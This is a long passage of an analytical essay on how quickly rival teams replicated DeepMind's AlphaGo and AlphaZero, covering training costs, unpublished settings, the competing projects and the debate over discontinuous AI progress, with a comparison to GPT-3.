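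Within hours of Pascutto's estimate, Álvaro Begué suggested other ways to save computation. He proposed practicing on a 9-by-9 board and using half as many blocks and half as many filters, which would cut the computation by a factor of eight. Pascutto replied that 400 playouts per move might be enough, which would cut it by another factor of four. The smaller network and fewer playouts would together reduce his estimate from 1,700 years to 53. He expected that ten people could then get some results in a few months, but he didn't know how much strength the program would lose.

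Another developer on the list had experimented with similar networks the year before and thought he had found improvements that would make training five to ten times faster. He planned to start from human games and train for about six months on two GPUs. He wanted to build a commercial program at 7-dan amateur level, so he did not need to repeat DeepMind's experiment exactly.

But nobody could be sure in 2017 which of these ideas would still help a program that learned from its own games. AlphaGo Zero's success had made adding Go knowledge back look like a mistake. Testing the ideas required self-play experiments, though not especially large ones. Each of Wu's tests lasted about two days. If they used the same hardware as the start of KataGo's main run, at most 20 GPUs, the hardware for each test would have cost about $3,000 to rent.

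A university group could have paid for a few such tests in 2017, but it would have needed a working self-play system and a reason to improve DeepMind's method instead of copying it. Training could therefore have become cheaper sooner, though probably not by the full factor of fifty, which also depended on Wu's new techniques and on settings he found by experiment.

### How far the cost has fallen

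In the 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Eric Jang compared a few thousand dollars with DeepMind's budget and research team, but he did not give that sum as the price of reaching a particular rating. A new program can avoid most of the cost of self-play by learning from KataGo's public games or networks. Unless the program produced its own games, a low price is not evidence that self-play has become cheap.

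Jang's figure would be plausible even for a program trained from scratch. Wu roughly estimated that KataGo, in 2019, reached strong professional level after 1.75 days of training and had passed the best humans by 7.5 days. The first stage used at most 20 GPUs, so it took no more than 35 GPU-days, or about $2,500 at 2018 prices. Passing the best humans cost about $14,000. GPUs have improved since then, so the same training should now cost less. Labor has become cheaper too. Jang had AI models run experiments as well as write code, and the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, thought they were already good at tuning settings but still poor at choosing what to investigate next.

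*Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes QZero, a program that trains without search to avoid the largest computation in self-play. Its single network estimates the result of every legal move. After each move in a training game, the program corrects its estimate using the network's evaluation of the next position, counting a good position for the opponent as bad for the player who just moved. Choosing a move takes one evaluation, compared with 800 playouts for AlphaZero.

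Because of this, QZero used one consumer GPU to play games and six to train the network, whereas AlphaZero used far more chips to play than to train. The QZero network's early estimates were meaningless, so Liu and Wang first trained it on the results of games. Three attempts failed without this step, and three succeeded with it. They ran the project on the seven GPUs for five months and spent the first two months adjusting the settings.

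Liu and Wang were comparing networks that played without search when they called QZero's performance "comparable to that of AlphaGo". QZero reached 5 dan on an online server, which they estimated as an Elo rating of 2,000 to 2,100. They put AlphaGo's network at about 2,200 without search, although DeepMind rated the policy network alone at 1,517 in its own ablation. The ratings come from different groups of players, so the comparisons are rough. But Liu and Wang put top professionals at 3,600 to 3,800, and a player rated 2,100 would beat one rated 3,600 about once in 5,600 games.

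QZero was still improving when tested, and adding search during play would probably make it much stronger. So far, though, it is not a way to train a superhuman program with less compute. Its training took about 1,060 GPU-days on cards slower than V100s. KataGo reached a strong amateur level in 2019 after at most 15 GPU-days, although it was using search when it was rated.

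## How much came from what DeepMind did not publish?

DeepMind did not publish the programs' code, their weights, or some of the settings rivals needed to repeat the training. The missing settings probably delayed Facebook's team by days or weeks, but they delayed Minigo's developers for longer. The missing weights mattered more, because anyone who had them could have skipped the training. But the papers DeepMind did publish helped rivals a lot. Almost every rival program followed one of them, and work on some of these programs began within a week of the paper's publication.

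### What the weights and the code would have saved

If DeepMind had published AlphaGo Zero's weights, anyone with a good graphics card could have had a superhuman program at once. Facebook's release of ELF OpenGo gives a rough idea of how much that would have helped. ELF's network won 94% of its games against Leela Zero's best network, a lead of about 480 Elo points. Leela Zero needed about a year to make up the difference, even with ELF's games to learn from.

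Tanksley and Wunsch thought that releasing the code and final weights would have made the results several orders of magnitude cheaper to replicate. That is plausible for someone who only wanted to run the program or test its strength, but checking that the training method worked would still have required millions of self-play games.

Matthew Lai, a co-author of the AlphaZero paper, gave his personal opinion on a computer chess forum about why DeepMind had not released the code (matthewlai, 2018, *Alphazero news*). He wrote that AlphaZero depended heavily on DeepMind's and Google's internal systems, so a release would take a lot of work and have little scientific value. He thought the ideas mattered more than the program, and that others could easily replicate them from the pseudocode.

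The first part of this is credible. Tencent gave the same reason for keeping PhoenixGo's training code private, and outsiders found Facebook's public code hard to reuse. But working code also contains solutions to practical problems that pseudocode leaves out, and ELF's developers had to find some of those solutions themselves. For example, batch normalization uses running averages of the numbers inside the network. In most software, these averages lagged behind as the network learned, which made the network play worse. Tian and colleagues fixed this by recalculating the averages after every 1,000 training batches.

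They also learned to hold off training until the system had collected enough games, because otherwise the network quickly memorized the first few. The 55% test could also be biased, because a server that requests 1,000 test games and counts the first 400 to finish will count too many short games.

DeepMind eventually released a new version of AlphaZero in OpenSpiel, its free software for research on games, as Birchfield noted in a forum post, *Deepmind releases AlphaZero code*. OpenSpiel first came out in August 2019, two months after KataGo had beaten ELF, so this code came too late to help the early rivals.

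### The settings that rivals had to guess

Tian and colleagues listed four details they could not find in the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero papers. The table compares their choices with what DeepMind published before and after.

| Detail | What it does | 2016 AlphaGo | ELF's choice | AlphaZero pseudocode, December 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUCT constant | Sets how much the search explores | 5 | 1.5 | 1.25, rising in long searches |
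| Virtual loss | Steers parallel playouts towards different moves | 3 | 1 | Not listed |
| AlphaZero's replay buffer | Holds the recent games used for training | – | 500,000 games | 1 million games |
| AlphaGo Zero's self-play hardware | Sets how fast the program produces games | 50 GPUs | 2,000 GPUs | Not listed |

DeepMind had been more open in 2016. The first AlphaGo paper listed the main search settings and the hardware for each stage of training. DeepMind used 50 GPUs for three weeks to train the policy network on human games, for one day to improve it by self-play, and for one week to train the value network. That comes to about 4 GPU-years, not counting the computing time to generate the 30 million games used to train the value network.

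In February 2019, Tian and colleagues still described AlphaZero's PUCT constant and buffer size as unspecified, although Silver and colleagues had included both in the pseudocode two months earlier. Facebook's ELF prototype had beaten top professionals before that pseudocode appeared, so Facebook reached that level without the published values.

The missing hardware figure made it harder to plan a project but did not affect how well a program would play. Because of it, Pascutto first estimated that AlphaGo Zero's games would take seven years of computing instead of 1,700. About seven weeks after the AlphaGo Zero paper, DeepMind stated in the AlphaZero preprint that AlphaZero had used 5,000 TPUs. AlphaZero was a different program, but the figure gave rivals a realistic idea of the scale.

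A replay buffer that is too small lets the network memorize the games, and one that is too large trains it on games by much weaker versions of itself. ELF's buffer was half the size of AlphaZero's, and training still worked. Tian and colleagues suspected that a larger buffer might have helped late in training, when the latest networks were playing very similar games, but they did not test this.

A fifth detail was unclear. In self-play, AlphaGo Zero chose moves at random in proportion to their visits for the first 30 moves, and then always played the most visited move. Rivals couldn't tell whether the network should also learn only the most visited move in those later positions. ELF's developers trained it on the full visit proportions throughout, and the pseudocode later confirmed this choice.

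### How much the exploration constant mattered

Published values of the PUCT constant are hard to compare because programs score results on different scales. The AlphaZero paper describes a loss as −1 and a win as 1, but Lai wrote that all of AlphaZero's values were between 0 and 1. Using the 0-to-1 scale halves the constant needed for the same effect.

AlphaZero's constant also grew with the number of playouts (N) that had passed through a position:

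c = 1.25 + ln((N + 19,653) / 19,652)

In a training search of 800 playouts, c rises only from 1.25 to 1.29. In a search of 80,000 playouts, the number ELF used against professionals, c reaches about 2.9. The growth therefore has little effect on training but makes long searches explore more.

On AlphaZero's 0-to-1 scale, the 2016 AlphaGo's constant of 5 equals 2.5, so a rival who copied it would have started at twice AlphaZero's constant. ELF's constant of 1.5 equals 0.75 if its values ran from −1 to 1. Programs with quite different constants could therefore become very strong, although each would probably have been somewhat stronger with a better one.

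Facebook's test of three constants gives an idea of what this gap could cost. Each of the three shortened runs lasted more than 290,000 batches, so together they would have taken at least nine days at the speed of ELF's main run. If the runs used all 2,000 GPUs, they took about 51 GPU-years, which would have cost $1.3 million to rent.

The actual delay may have been shorter, because the team had already found in earlier experiments that 1.5 worked well. A team can also choose the constant with less computation by taking a network it has already trained and playing matches with different search settings, much as DeepMind did between its two AlphaGo Zero runs.

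### How much virtual loss mattered

The virtual loss constant sets the size of the temporary penalty that keeps parallel playouts from all following the same path. If it is too small, playouts duplicate each other's work, and if it is too large, it pushes them towards bad moves.

Tian and colleagues tested seven settings with the ELF prototype, each against the default of 1:

| Virtual loss | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
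|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of games won | 22% | 37% | 49% | 50% | 32% | 36% | 30% |

The worst setting, 0.1, lowered the rating by about 220 Elo points. Copying the 2016 paper's value of 3 would have lowered it by about 100, half as much as ELF gained by doubling its playouts. The results are somewhat noisy, since a setting of 2 did worse than 3, but values between 0.5 and 1 clearly did best.

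This test measured how well a finished network played, so we can't infer from it how the setting would affect training. It also took much less compute than the test of the PUCT constant, because the team didn't have to train a new network for each value, so a small group could have run the same test.

### The value of an untried move

The most damaging gap was probably about the scale of a number that DeepMind had published. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, the search gives each untried move a starting average of 0, which means an even chance of winning on a scale from −1 to 1 but a certain loss on a scale from 0 to 1. Readers of the papers had good reason to assume the first scale, but AlphaZero used the second.

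The difference has a large effect on the search. Suppose the best move so far has a probability of 50%, wins 55% of its playouts and receives 60% of all playouts, while another move has a probability of 2% and is untried. With c = 1.25 and results between 0 and 1, a search that assumes untried moves have an even chance of winning will try the second move after about 55 playouts, while one that assumes they lose will wait until about 570. The search that assumes a loss therefore spends most of its 800 playouts looking more deeply at the few moves the network prefers.

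This was the setting that finally made Minigo much stronger. A single sentence in the paper could have saved its developers months.

Other programs succeeded without AlphaZero's value for untried moves. KataGo overtook ELF while giving an untried move a value slightly below that of the position before it. The best value also depends on the other search settings, so a group that copied most of AlphaZero's search but misread its value for untried moves could do worse than one that tuned the whole search itself.

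### What Leela Chess Zero's volunteers had guessed

Leela Chess Zero, the chess version of Leela Zero, provides a broader test of how much the details mattered. Gary Linscott, a co-author of the chess program Stockfish, started the project, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*. Its volunteers spent most of 2018 training the program without DeepMind's pseudocode. They could finally check their guesses when it came out that December. The project's blog post, Leela Chess Zero's *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018), listed eight differences. One was harmless, since the volunteers had been producing new networks four times as often as DeepMind. At least four others could have affected the program's strength:

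- Leela Chess Zero chose moves with some randomness throughout each training game, as the preprint had described. According to the pseudocode, AlphaZero stopped after each player's first 15 moves. Because random mistakes continued into the endgame, Leela's network had learned to expect them and was too optimistic about drawn positions.
- It trained on the latest 500,000 games instead of the latest million.
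- Its PUCT constant was fixed at 3.4, or 1.7 on AlphaZero's scale. In long searches, it tended to settle on one move and never switch.
- It valued an untried move according to the position before it, whereas AlphaZero counted the move as a loss.

The final AlphaZero paper still didn't mention that the random choices stopped, so the text and the pseudocode seemed to disagree. The user crem, who had written the blog post, asked about this on the forum. Lai, a co-author of the paper, replied 15 minutes later that the pseudocode was right, which meant the volunteers had been training with the wrong setting for months.

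Despite these differences and the missing details, volunteers brought Leela Chess Zero close to AlphaZero's level in chess within a year of the preprint. Laskos (2018), in *Alphazero news*, wrote that it heavily beat Stockfish 8, the version AlphaZero had played, with results similar to those in DeepMind's paper. It lost slightly to the newer Stockfish 10. By Laskos's measure, his hardware favored the neural network about 2.5 times as much as DeepMind's had, so the two programs may not have been equally strong.

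In February 2019, Leela Chess Zero lost the final of a major computer chess championship to Stockfish, 49.5 to 50.5. It won the next final in May, 53.5 to 46.5. The corrected settings may have helped, but both programs were also improving in other ways.

Tanksley and Wunsch used Leela Chess Zero as their main example of what they called crowdsourced reverse engineering. Members of a public forum suggested improvements, programmers added them to the code, and volunteers' computers played the games, as they did for Leela Zero. Unlike Leela Zero's volunteers, the chess volunteers could download strong conventional programs and measure their progress against them.

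The AlphaGo Zero paper describes every layer of the neural network, so Tanksley and Wunsch overstated what DeepMind had withheld when they wrote that it had not provided the network's design. The volunteers mainly had to work out how to run the search and the training.

### What the papers gave away

Fine Art, MuGo (the forerunner of Minigo) and the university program in Taiwan all followed the first AlphaGo paper. Tencent began considering Fine Art on the day that paper became news.

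Tanksley and Wunsch wrote that attempts to replicate the 2016 program had failed because enough human games were hard to get. But DeepMind had trained its policy network on 160,000 games from KGS, a server whose games anyone could download. The success of Tencent's Fine Art is better evidence of what a rival could do with the paper, although Tencent also made its own improvements.

The 2017 paper led to more projects, and they started sooner. By the end of November, both Leela Zero and Minigo were playing training games. Facebook's start date is less clear. According to the release post, work began in 2018, but a timeline in Tian's slides seems to put the start soon after the AlphaGo Zero paper. If the slides are right, the first version of ELF took about six months to build, rather than at most four.

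DeepMind's papers therefore shortened the lag, though what they left out lengthened it. The fairest comparison is with a DeepMind that published nothing, and the closest example is the months before it published a paper on Master.

### Nine months with Master's results but no paper

From early January to mid-October 2017, the Go world knew how strong Master was, but DeepMind had not published how it worked. This gap was a kind of natural experiment. Rivals should have caught up during these months if they could work out the method from the earlier paper and Master's games, or progressed faster after October if they needed a new paper.

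Rivals made progress before October. By March, Fine Art was beating champions in most of its online games, and DeepZenGo was roughly level with top professionals. But no rival publicly matched Master's record of 60 straight wins, or showed that it could regularly beat top professionals while giving them a two-stone handicap.

Within seven months of October, Fine Art was beating professionals who had two handicap stones, and Leela Zero, ELF and Golaxy had also beaten professionals.

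Fine Art's improvement is hard to attribute to the AlphaGo Zero paper. About ten months passed between its UEC Cup win and its handicap games, seven of them before the paper appeared. At a steady rate of improvement, Fine Art would have made about 70% of its progress in those seven months. But if Tencent adopted the paper's method, most of the improvement could have come in the last three. Tencent never disclosed enough to show which happened.

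The evidence is clearer for the public programs. Leela Zero, ELF, PhoenixGo and Minigo all copied the "zero" training method from DeepMind's paper, and none of their developers is known to have tried it on a large scale before the paper came out. If DeepMind had described Master's training in January 2017, these projects could perhaps have started up to nine months earlier. The gain would probably have been smaller for Facebook's ELF, because Nvidia didn't announce the V100 chips it used until May.

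Rivals also had information beyond Master's games. In a question-and-answer session with AlphaGo Zero's developers on Reddit, one reader recalled that DeepMind had announced in advance that it would experiment with pure self-play. People had doubted this would work because both self-play and training with deep networks were known to be unstable. The reader added that the paper barely explained how DeepMind had avoided this instability. David Silver replied that AlphaGo Zero's approach was quite different from the usual methods. A rival could therefore have guessed the general direction before October, but had good reasons not to commit millions of games to it.

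### Which ideas did others already have?

Other groups had developed several parts of the 2016 AlphaGo on their own. According to course notes from the University of Alberta, DeepMind and the University of Edinburgh independently trained networks to predict expert moves. Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey at Edinburgh reached 44% accuracy. Chris Maddison and colleagues, whose team included two people who later co-wrote DeepMind's AlphaGo paper, reached 55%. Both groups published their work between December 2014 and February 2015.

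In November 2015, Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu at Facebook described darkforest, which combined a policy network with tree search, as AlphaGo did. AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui, but DeepMind was still keeping the match secret, so Facebook's team could not have copied the idea from the AlphaGo paper.

The value network was the main part that rivals lacked. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo without it was rated 2,416, almost 500 points above Crazy Stone. Fan Hui was rated 2,908 on the same scale, so this version would have won only about 6% of games against him. Other groups could probably have used ideas that were already public to build programs clearly stronger than those of 2015, but they would have needed more hardware or another improvement to beat professionals.

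Some of AlphaGo Zero's ideas were also circulating outside DeepMind. Tristan Cazenave applied residual networks to Go at about the same time as DeepMind. In 2014, researchers trained a network to imitate a tree search in Atari games but did not use the network to improve the search. In *Paper discussion* on a Go forum, emeraldemon responded to the 2016 paper by asking whether networks that started from random play and learned without human games would "ever get off the ground."

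The closest match to AlphaGo Zero was Expert Iteration, a method that Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber of University College London published in May 2017. They tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. As in AlphaGo Zero, a neural network learned to imitate the choices of a tree search and then guided the next search.

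The program started training without human games and beat MoHex, a former champion Hex program. But the researchers used a 9-by-9 board and much less computing power than DeepMind did, and the program's search still included rollouts.

DeepMind did not take the idea from this paper, because *Nature* had received the AlphaGo Zero manuscript on 7 April, the month before. The two groups may have had some contact, since David Silver also held a post at University College London. Still, a small university team developed the central idea and made it public five months before the AlphaGo Zero paper came out.

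No Go team is known to have used Expert Iteration in those five months. Five months is a short time to build a new program, but Pascutto published code six days after DeepMind's paper. Go programmers may not have noticed a paper about Hex, or may have doubted that the method would work on a board more than four times as large. The AlphaGo Zero paper gave them detailed instructions for Go and evidence that the resulting program could beat Master. Without DeepMind, someone would probably have tried the same method on Go eventually, but they would have had to pay for millions of games before knowing whether it worked.

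## How much came from how few groups were trying?

Few groups had both the computers to match AlphaGo and a reason to try. That probably explains about half of the 26 months between the Lee Sedol match and Facebook's release of ELF OpenGo. It explains much less of the 11 months that Tencent's Fine Art took, because Tencent had started work before the match.

### Who was trying, from 2015 to 2018

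Before 2016, most strong Go programs had one or two developers. Yoji Ojima wrote Zen, and Hideki Kato extended it to run on several computers, according to American Go E-Journal's *Computer Go/AI*. Rémi Coulom wrote Crazy Stone. In a translated interview summarized by the forum user pookpooi (2016) in *Deep Zen Go*, Facebook's Yuandong Tian called darkforest a one-man project started from scratch in 2015. He also said that some of DeepMind's team had ten years of experience with Go programs.

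DeepMind had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo. The largest version it tested ran on 280 GPUs, while the largest version of darkforest ran on 64. Brundage knew of no other rival that definitely used GPUs, and found none with more than about 36 ordinary processors.

| Project | Started | Team | Backing | Known hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | By 2015 | 15–20 people | Google | Up to 280 GPUs in play |
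| darkforest | 2015 | 1–2 people | Facebook | Up to 64 GPUs in play |
| Zen, later DeepZenGo | By 2015 | 2 people, with helpers from 2016 | Dwango, from March 2016 | 4 GPUs in play, March 2017 |
| Crazy Stone | By 2015 | 1 person | None | No GPUs until 2016 |
| Fine Art | 2016 | 13 people | Tencent | Not disclosed |
| CGI | By 2017 | University group | National Chiao Tung University | Not disclosed |
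| Leela Zero | 2017 | 1 main programmer and volunteers | Donated computers | Equal to 50–100 high-end GPUs |
| Minigo | 2017 | A few Google employees | Google | 600–800 TPUs |
| PhoenixGo | By January 2018 | A few engineers | Tencent | Thousands of idle servers |
| ELF OpenGo | 2017 or 2018 | Research team | Facebook | 2,000 GPUs |
| Golaxy | 2018 | Start-up company | An investment firm | A few dozen GPUs |
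| KataGo | 2018 | 1 person | Jane Street | Up to 35 GPUs |

By this count, there were four serious efforts in 2015, five or six in 2016, about eight in 2017 and at least seven in 2018. The table may miss some private projects. Only Google, Tencent and Dwango kept a company-backed program going through most of 2016.

Dozens of other people wrote Go programs, but with few resources. The forum thread *The 1st World AI Go Open 2017* (2017) lists 12 entrants in an August tournament: four from China, three from Japan, and one each from South Korea, Taiwan, the United States, Belgium and France. One entrant played worse than a 20-kyu beginner. An online event the following month had only two programs, each using a single consumer GPU, according to *Autumn 2017 Slow KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2017).

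Even so, a small group could compete using the 2016 method. CGI, the Taiwanese university program, won all five of its preliminary games at the August tournament, including games against DeepZenGo and Tencent's Fine Art. DeepZenGo then beat both CGI and Fine Art in the knockout rounds. Single games aren't enough to rank the three programs, and their hardware is unknown, but CGI was at least close enough to Fine Art to win a game.

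### Who could have paid for a full run

Renting the hardware to train AlphaZero would have cost between $0.5 million and $12 million, which many technology companies could have afforded. Besides DeepMind, only three companies publicly supplied the computers for a large training run of this kind: Facebook for ELF, Google for Minigo and Tencent for PhoenixGo. Leela Zero's volunteers also completed one, but took more than a year.

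*Tencent Throws Computing Muscle Into Go* (Yang, 2017) described Tencent as racing its Chinese rivals Baidu and Alibaba in AI. Both rivals had large data centers and their own AI researchers, but neither showed a leading Go program in public during these years. Microsoft and Amazon did not show one either.

Facebook is the clearest case of a company that could have done more. Its program darkforest came second in the UEC Cup in March 2016, but Facebook then released no stronger Go program until ELF, two years later. It also never tried to repeat AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run, although its 2,000 GPUs could have played the games in about ten weeks.

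### Why most companies stayed out

The first program to beat a world champion was news around the world, but a second would mainly interest Go players. Quartz's *Google’s Alpha Go now has a serious game-playing rival* said computer Go had become "a one-horse race" by early 2017 and presented Fine Art as the first serious challenger.

There was also little money in building Go programs. A March 2017 tournament offered a top prize of 30 million yen, or about $270,000, American Go E-Journal reported. That was one of the largest prizes in Go, but only one program could enter. The prize was also only about a seventh of what it would have cost to rent the hardware for ELF's training. At the World AI Go Open, the champion program played a human professional for 70,000 yuan, or roughly $10,000. Developers could also sell their programs, but the customers were mostly amateur players.

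When AlphaGo retired in May 2017, rivals lost the one opponent they could have become famous by beating. Law (2018), in *China’s Tencent AI Program Beats Go World Champion*, wrote that AlphaGo "was then made to quit while it was ahead". Dwango's team had set out in March 2016 to beat AlphaGo within 6 to 12 months, but never got to play it.

### What Tencent, Dwango and Facebook hoped to gain

The companies that tried had other reasons. Tencent ran one of China's largest online Go services, so it could offer a strong program to many players immediately. Fine Art's team leader, Liu Yongsheng, told Synced that the work would also help with AI for Tencent's other games, and perhaps one day with self-driving cars, finance and health care.

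The most concrete of these plans was for video games. China Daily's *Local tech majors mine data to develop top online games* (2017) reported that Tencent would use what it had learned to create tougher computer opponents, which expert players had long wanted. The head of its AI lab did not rule out using the techniques in *League of Legends*.

Politics and personal interest may also have mattered. According to Yang, Tencent and many other companies were answering the Chinese government's call for advanced AI products. Two of the executives overseeing Fine Art's team were strong amateur Go players, ranked 3 dan and 5 dan.

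Matches between people and programs gave Dwango something to broadcast on its video site. The commentary on DeepZenGo's first game against Cho Chikun drew 20,000 viewers. According to pookpooi, Zen's developers had approached Dwango because Zen was a personal project and they lacked the servers and deep learning knowledge to catch up on their own.

Facebook mainly wanted to help researchers who couldn't afford such a training run. This gave it a reason to repeat another company's result. Doing so would have brought Facebook little credit if it had kept the program private.

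### Would more competitors have shortened the lag?

The case for blaming the lag on a lack of competitors goes as follows:

1. Many companies had the money, hardware and staff to match AlphaGo.
2. Most of them did not try.
3. Those that tried needed about a year or less.
4. The lag was therefore mostly time when few capable groups were working on the problem, so it overstates how hard AlphaGo was to match.

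The claim about money and hardware is strong for large companies. Staff were harder to find, but they did not need to be experts on Go. Liu knew little about computer Go when he started, and Tencent's AI lab was less than a year old when Fine Art won the UEC Cup, according to TechNode's *Tencent’s Fine Art wins Computer Go UEC Cup* (2017). But by then the lab had more than 50 AI scientists and 200 engineers, and few companies could have assembled such a group in 2016.

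It is harder to show that most companies did not try. A company that failed would have had little reason to announce it, so some that seem to have stayed out may have tried and given up. Such failures would also weaken the claim about how long the work took, because we mainly see the projects that succeeded.

The visible projects support that claim if the goal was to beat professionals. Fine Art, DeepZenGo, Minigo, ELF and KataGo each reached professional level within about a year of starting.

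Matching the newest AlphaGo was harder because DeepMind kept improving it. In March 2016, Dwango's team estimated that AlphaGo was 500 Elo points stronger than Zen. They expected to close that gap by gaining 400 points from better pattern recognition and 200 from other changes. But they were aiming at the version that had beaten Fan Hui. DeepMind later rated AlphaGo Lee, which played eight days after the project's launch, 595 points above that version.

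More competitors would therefore have affected some lags more than others. Fine Art's 11 months included no waiting, so extra teams could have helped only if one of them had worked faster. Suppose that a capable team needed between 6 and 18 months, with every length equally likely. If several teams worked independently, the fastest would on average finish after:

6 + 12 / (number of teams + 1) months

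That gives 10 months for two teams and 7 months for eleven. If Tencent and Dwango had faced nine more competitors like themselves, the first rival might have matched superhuman play about three months sooner. The range of 6 to 18 months is only a guess, but with any such range, each extra team helps less than the one before, and adding teams can't cut the time below the minimum anyone would need.

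The lag for public programs would have changed more. If Facebook had assigned a larger team to darkforest in March 2016 and taken as long as Tencent, it could have released a program at the level of top professionals in about March 2017, 14 months before ELF came out. This assumes that Facebook would have done as well as Tencent with the 2016 method, and DeepZenGo's slower progress makes that less certain.

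A lack of attempts may explain most of the 32-month gap for the 40-block AlphaGo Zero, because no rival is known to have copied DeepMind's longer training run at full scale.

### Did companies stay out because of the cost?

If groups stayed out because training was too expensive, the lack of competitors is partly another effect of the cost of computing. Companies usually start a project only if they expect the benefit to exceed the cost, and the benefits in Go were small, so even a moderate cost could have kept them away.

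For individuals, this objection is clearly right. Coulom estimated that AlphaGo's hardware had cost about $1 million, which he could not afford, and he did not expect his program, Crazy Stone, to catch up. He also pointed out that the AlphaGo paper described only the methods that worked, so failed experiments could have made the whole project much more expensive.

More teams entered after the AlphaGo Zero paper than after the first AlphaGo paper, although the new method needed far more computing power. This suggests that cost was not the main obstacle for large companies.

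The comparison is imperfect because AlphaGo Zero's method was simpler and took fewer people to copy, and free software and GPUs had both improved. Still, large companies seem to have responded more to a clear method they could follow and good publicity than to the price of computing.

### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

AlphaGo also became evidence in a wider dispute about whether one AI developer could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks one could. In a September 2021 discussion with Christiano, he said AlphaGo contained very little new technology compared with earlier AI systems, yet broke the trend in Go strength. If a small technical step caused such a large jump in Go, another could do the same in other fields.

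Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects more gradual progress, said that rapid progress in Go was possible because there had been "extremely little investment in playing better go". To predict AlphaGo Zero's strength, he would have estimated how progress depends on spending, then applied that estimate to the change from a single programmer to a large team at DeepMind.

Christiano accepted that the jump was large. When he, Cotra and Yudkowsky returned to the subject a week later, he estimated that Go programs had previously improved by about 200 Elo points per year. DeepMind's best program was about 3,200 points stronger than the programs of 2012, a gain that would have taken 16 years at that rate. DeepMind took about five, which put it 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano subtracted at least two years for better hardware during play. He also thought that ratings based on self-play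 exaggerate gaps at the top. These adjustments reduced the lead to between seven and nine years, though his overall best guess was ten.

Christiano had first given the gap in handicap stones, which made it look smaller. Yudkowsky objected that, in hindsight, anyone could choose whichever scale made the jump seem predictable, and he called the rise from 5-dan amateur to 9-dan professional in four years enormous. Christiano replied that by one stone he meant a fixed number of Elo points, and that his chart of earlier progress came from 2014, before AlphaGo. By the end, they disagreed less about the size of the jump than about its cause.

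Brundage reported that game-AI specialists at a meeting about a year before AlphaGo's first win became public generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another group could speed up progress in Go. In 2015, Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved one form of poker, told Brundage that superhuman Go was at most five years away. These predictions favor Christiano's explanation because nobody could have adjusted them to fit the result.

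Brundage suggested adjusting AI records for hardware, data and effort, and keeping separate records for small and large projects. Comparing AlphaGo with Crazy Stone meant comparing a large project with a small one. He was interested in running Crazy Stone or Zen on as many computers as AlphaGo had used. That could show how much of the gap between the programs came from better methods, but not how much DeepMind gained from its larger team.

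The economist Robin Hanson, who had debated Yudkowsky on sudden progress for years, thought AlphaGo was not an unusual case. In *How Different AGI Software*, he argued that a Go program has narrow abilities, like an ordinary software product, and that a small team working in secret can sometimes make a large improvement to such a product all at once. He thought software that could do most human work would be more like a national economy, which improves through many small innovations by many teams.

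The research group AI Impacts raised a similar question about AlphaZero's ability to learn several games. It wrote in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that a jump in this ability would be stronger evidence of future jumps if people had already worked hard on the same goal, but it had not investigated whether they had. Programmers had been working on Go specifically for decades, but mostly in teams of one or two.

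Hobbyists and small teams had set the trend in Go, so being ten years ahead of it did not imply being ten years ahead of a competitor. Once Tencent invested in a team of 13, it caught up with AlphaGo Lee in under a year.

Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, from October 2017, said that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, the reason was Google's chips, DeepMind's expertise, or both. Within seven months, other teams had used AlphaGo Zero's method to beat professionals without Google's chips. But they all had DeepMind's paper, so their speed is weak evidence that rivals would quickly catch a developer that kept its methods secret.

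### How long did rivals take to match GPT-3?

Christiano also argued that sudden leads become less likely as more companies invest in a field. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in May 2020, is a useful comparison because large companies had much stronger commercial reasons to work on language than on Go. Ben Cottier studied GPT-3 and eight similar models in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*.

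This time DeepMind was one of the rivals. It produced a better model, Gopher, after seven months, but delayed publishing it by about nine months, according to Cottier's estimate. Meta, formerly Facebook, finished the first successful deliberate copy, OPT-175B, after 23 months and let approved researchers download the weights.

Cottier concluded that access to computing power was the main obstacle, followed by a lack of people with the right expertise. This table gives his estimates for the original and Meta's copy.

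| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Total computing cost, including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

He was 85% confident that, in the first two years, every publicly known model of this kind had come from a company that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million, sometimes working with a university or government. EleutherAI, an independent group, had tried to copy GPT-3 but had not succeeded.

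Small groups did better in Go than with large language models, partly because volunteers could divide the self-play games among their home computers. The chips that train a large language model have to exchange data constantly, so volunteers can't easily split the work over slow internet connections.

Publicity about GPT-3's abilities did the most to speed up its imitators, ahead of donated computing power and free software for training large models. News of AlphaGo's first win had similarly prompted Tencent to start work on Fine Art.

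Cottier found that DeepMind and Google's own AI labs faced a different obstacle. They already had the computers, engineers and data to build a model like GPT-3, but they had not realized that it would be so useful, or that language models would improve so predictably as they got larger. Even in a well-funded field, companies with the means to try an idea may not see its value until someone else demonstrates it. Cottier guessed that if OpenAI had not published its papers, another developer would have taken about six months to make the same discovery, with a likely range of 1 to 18 months.
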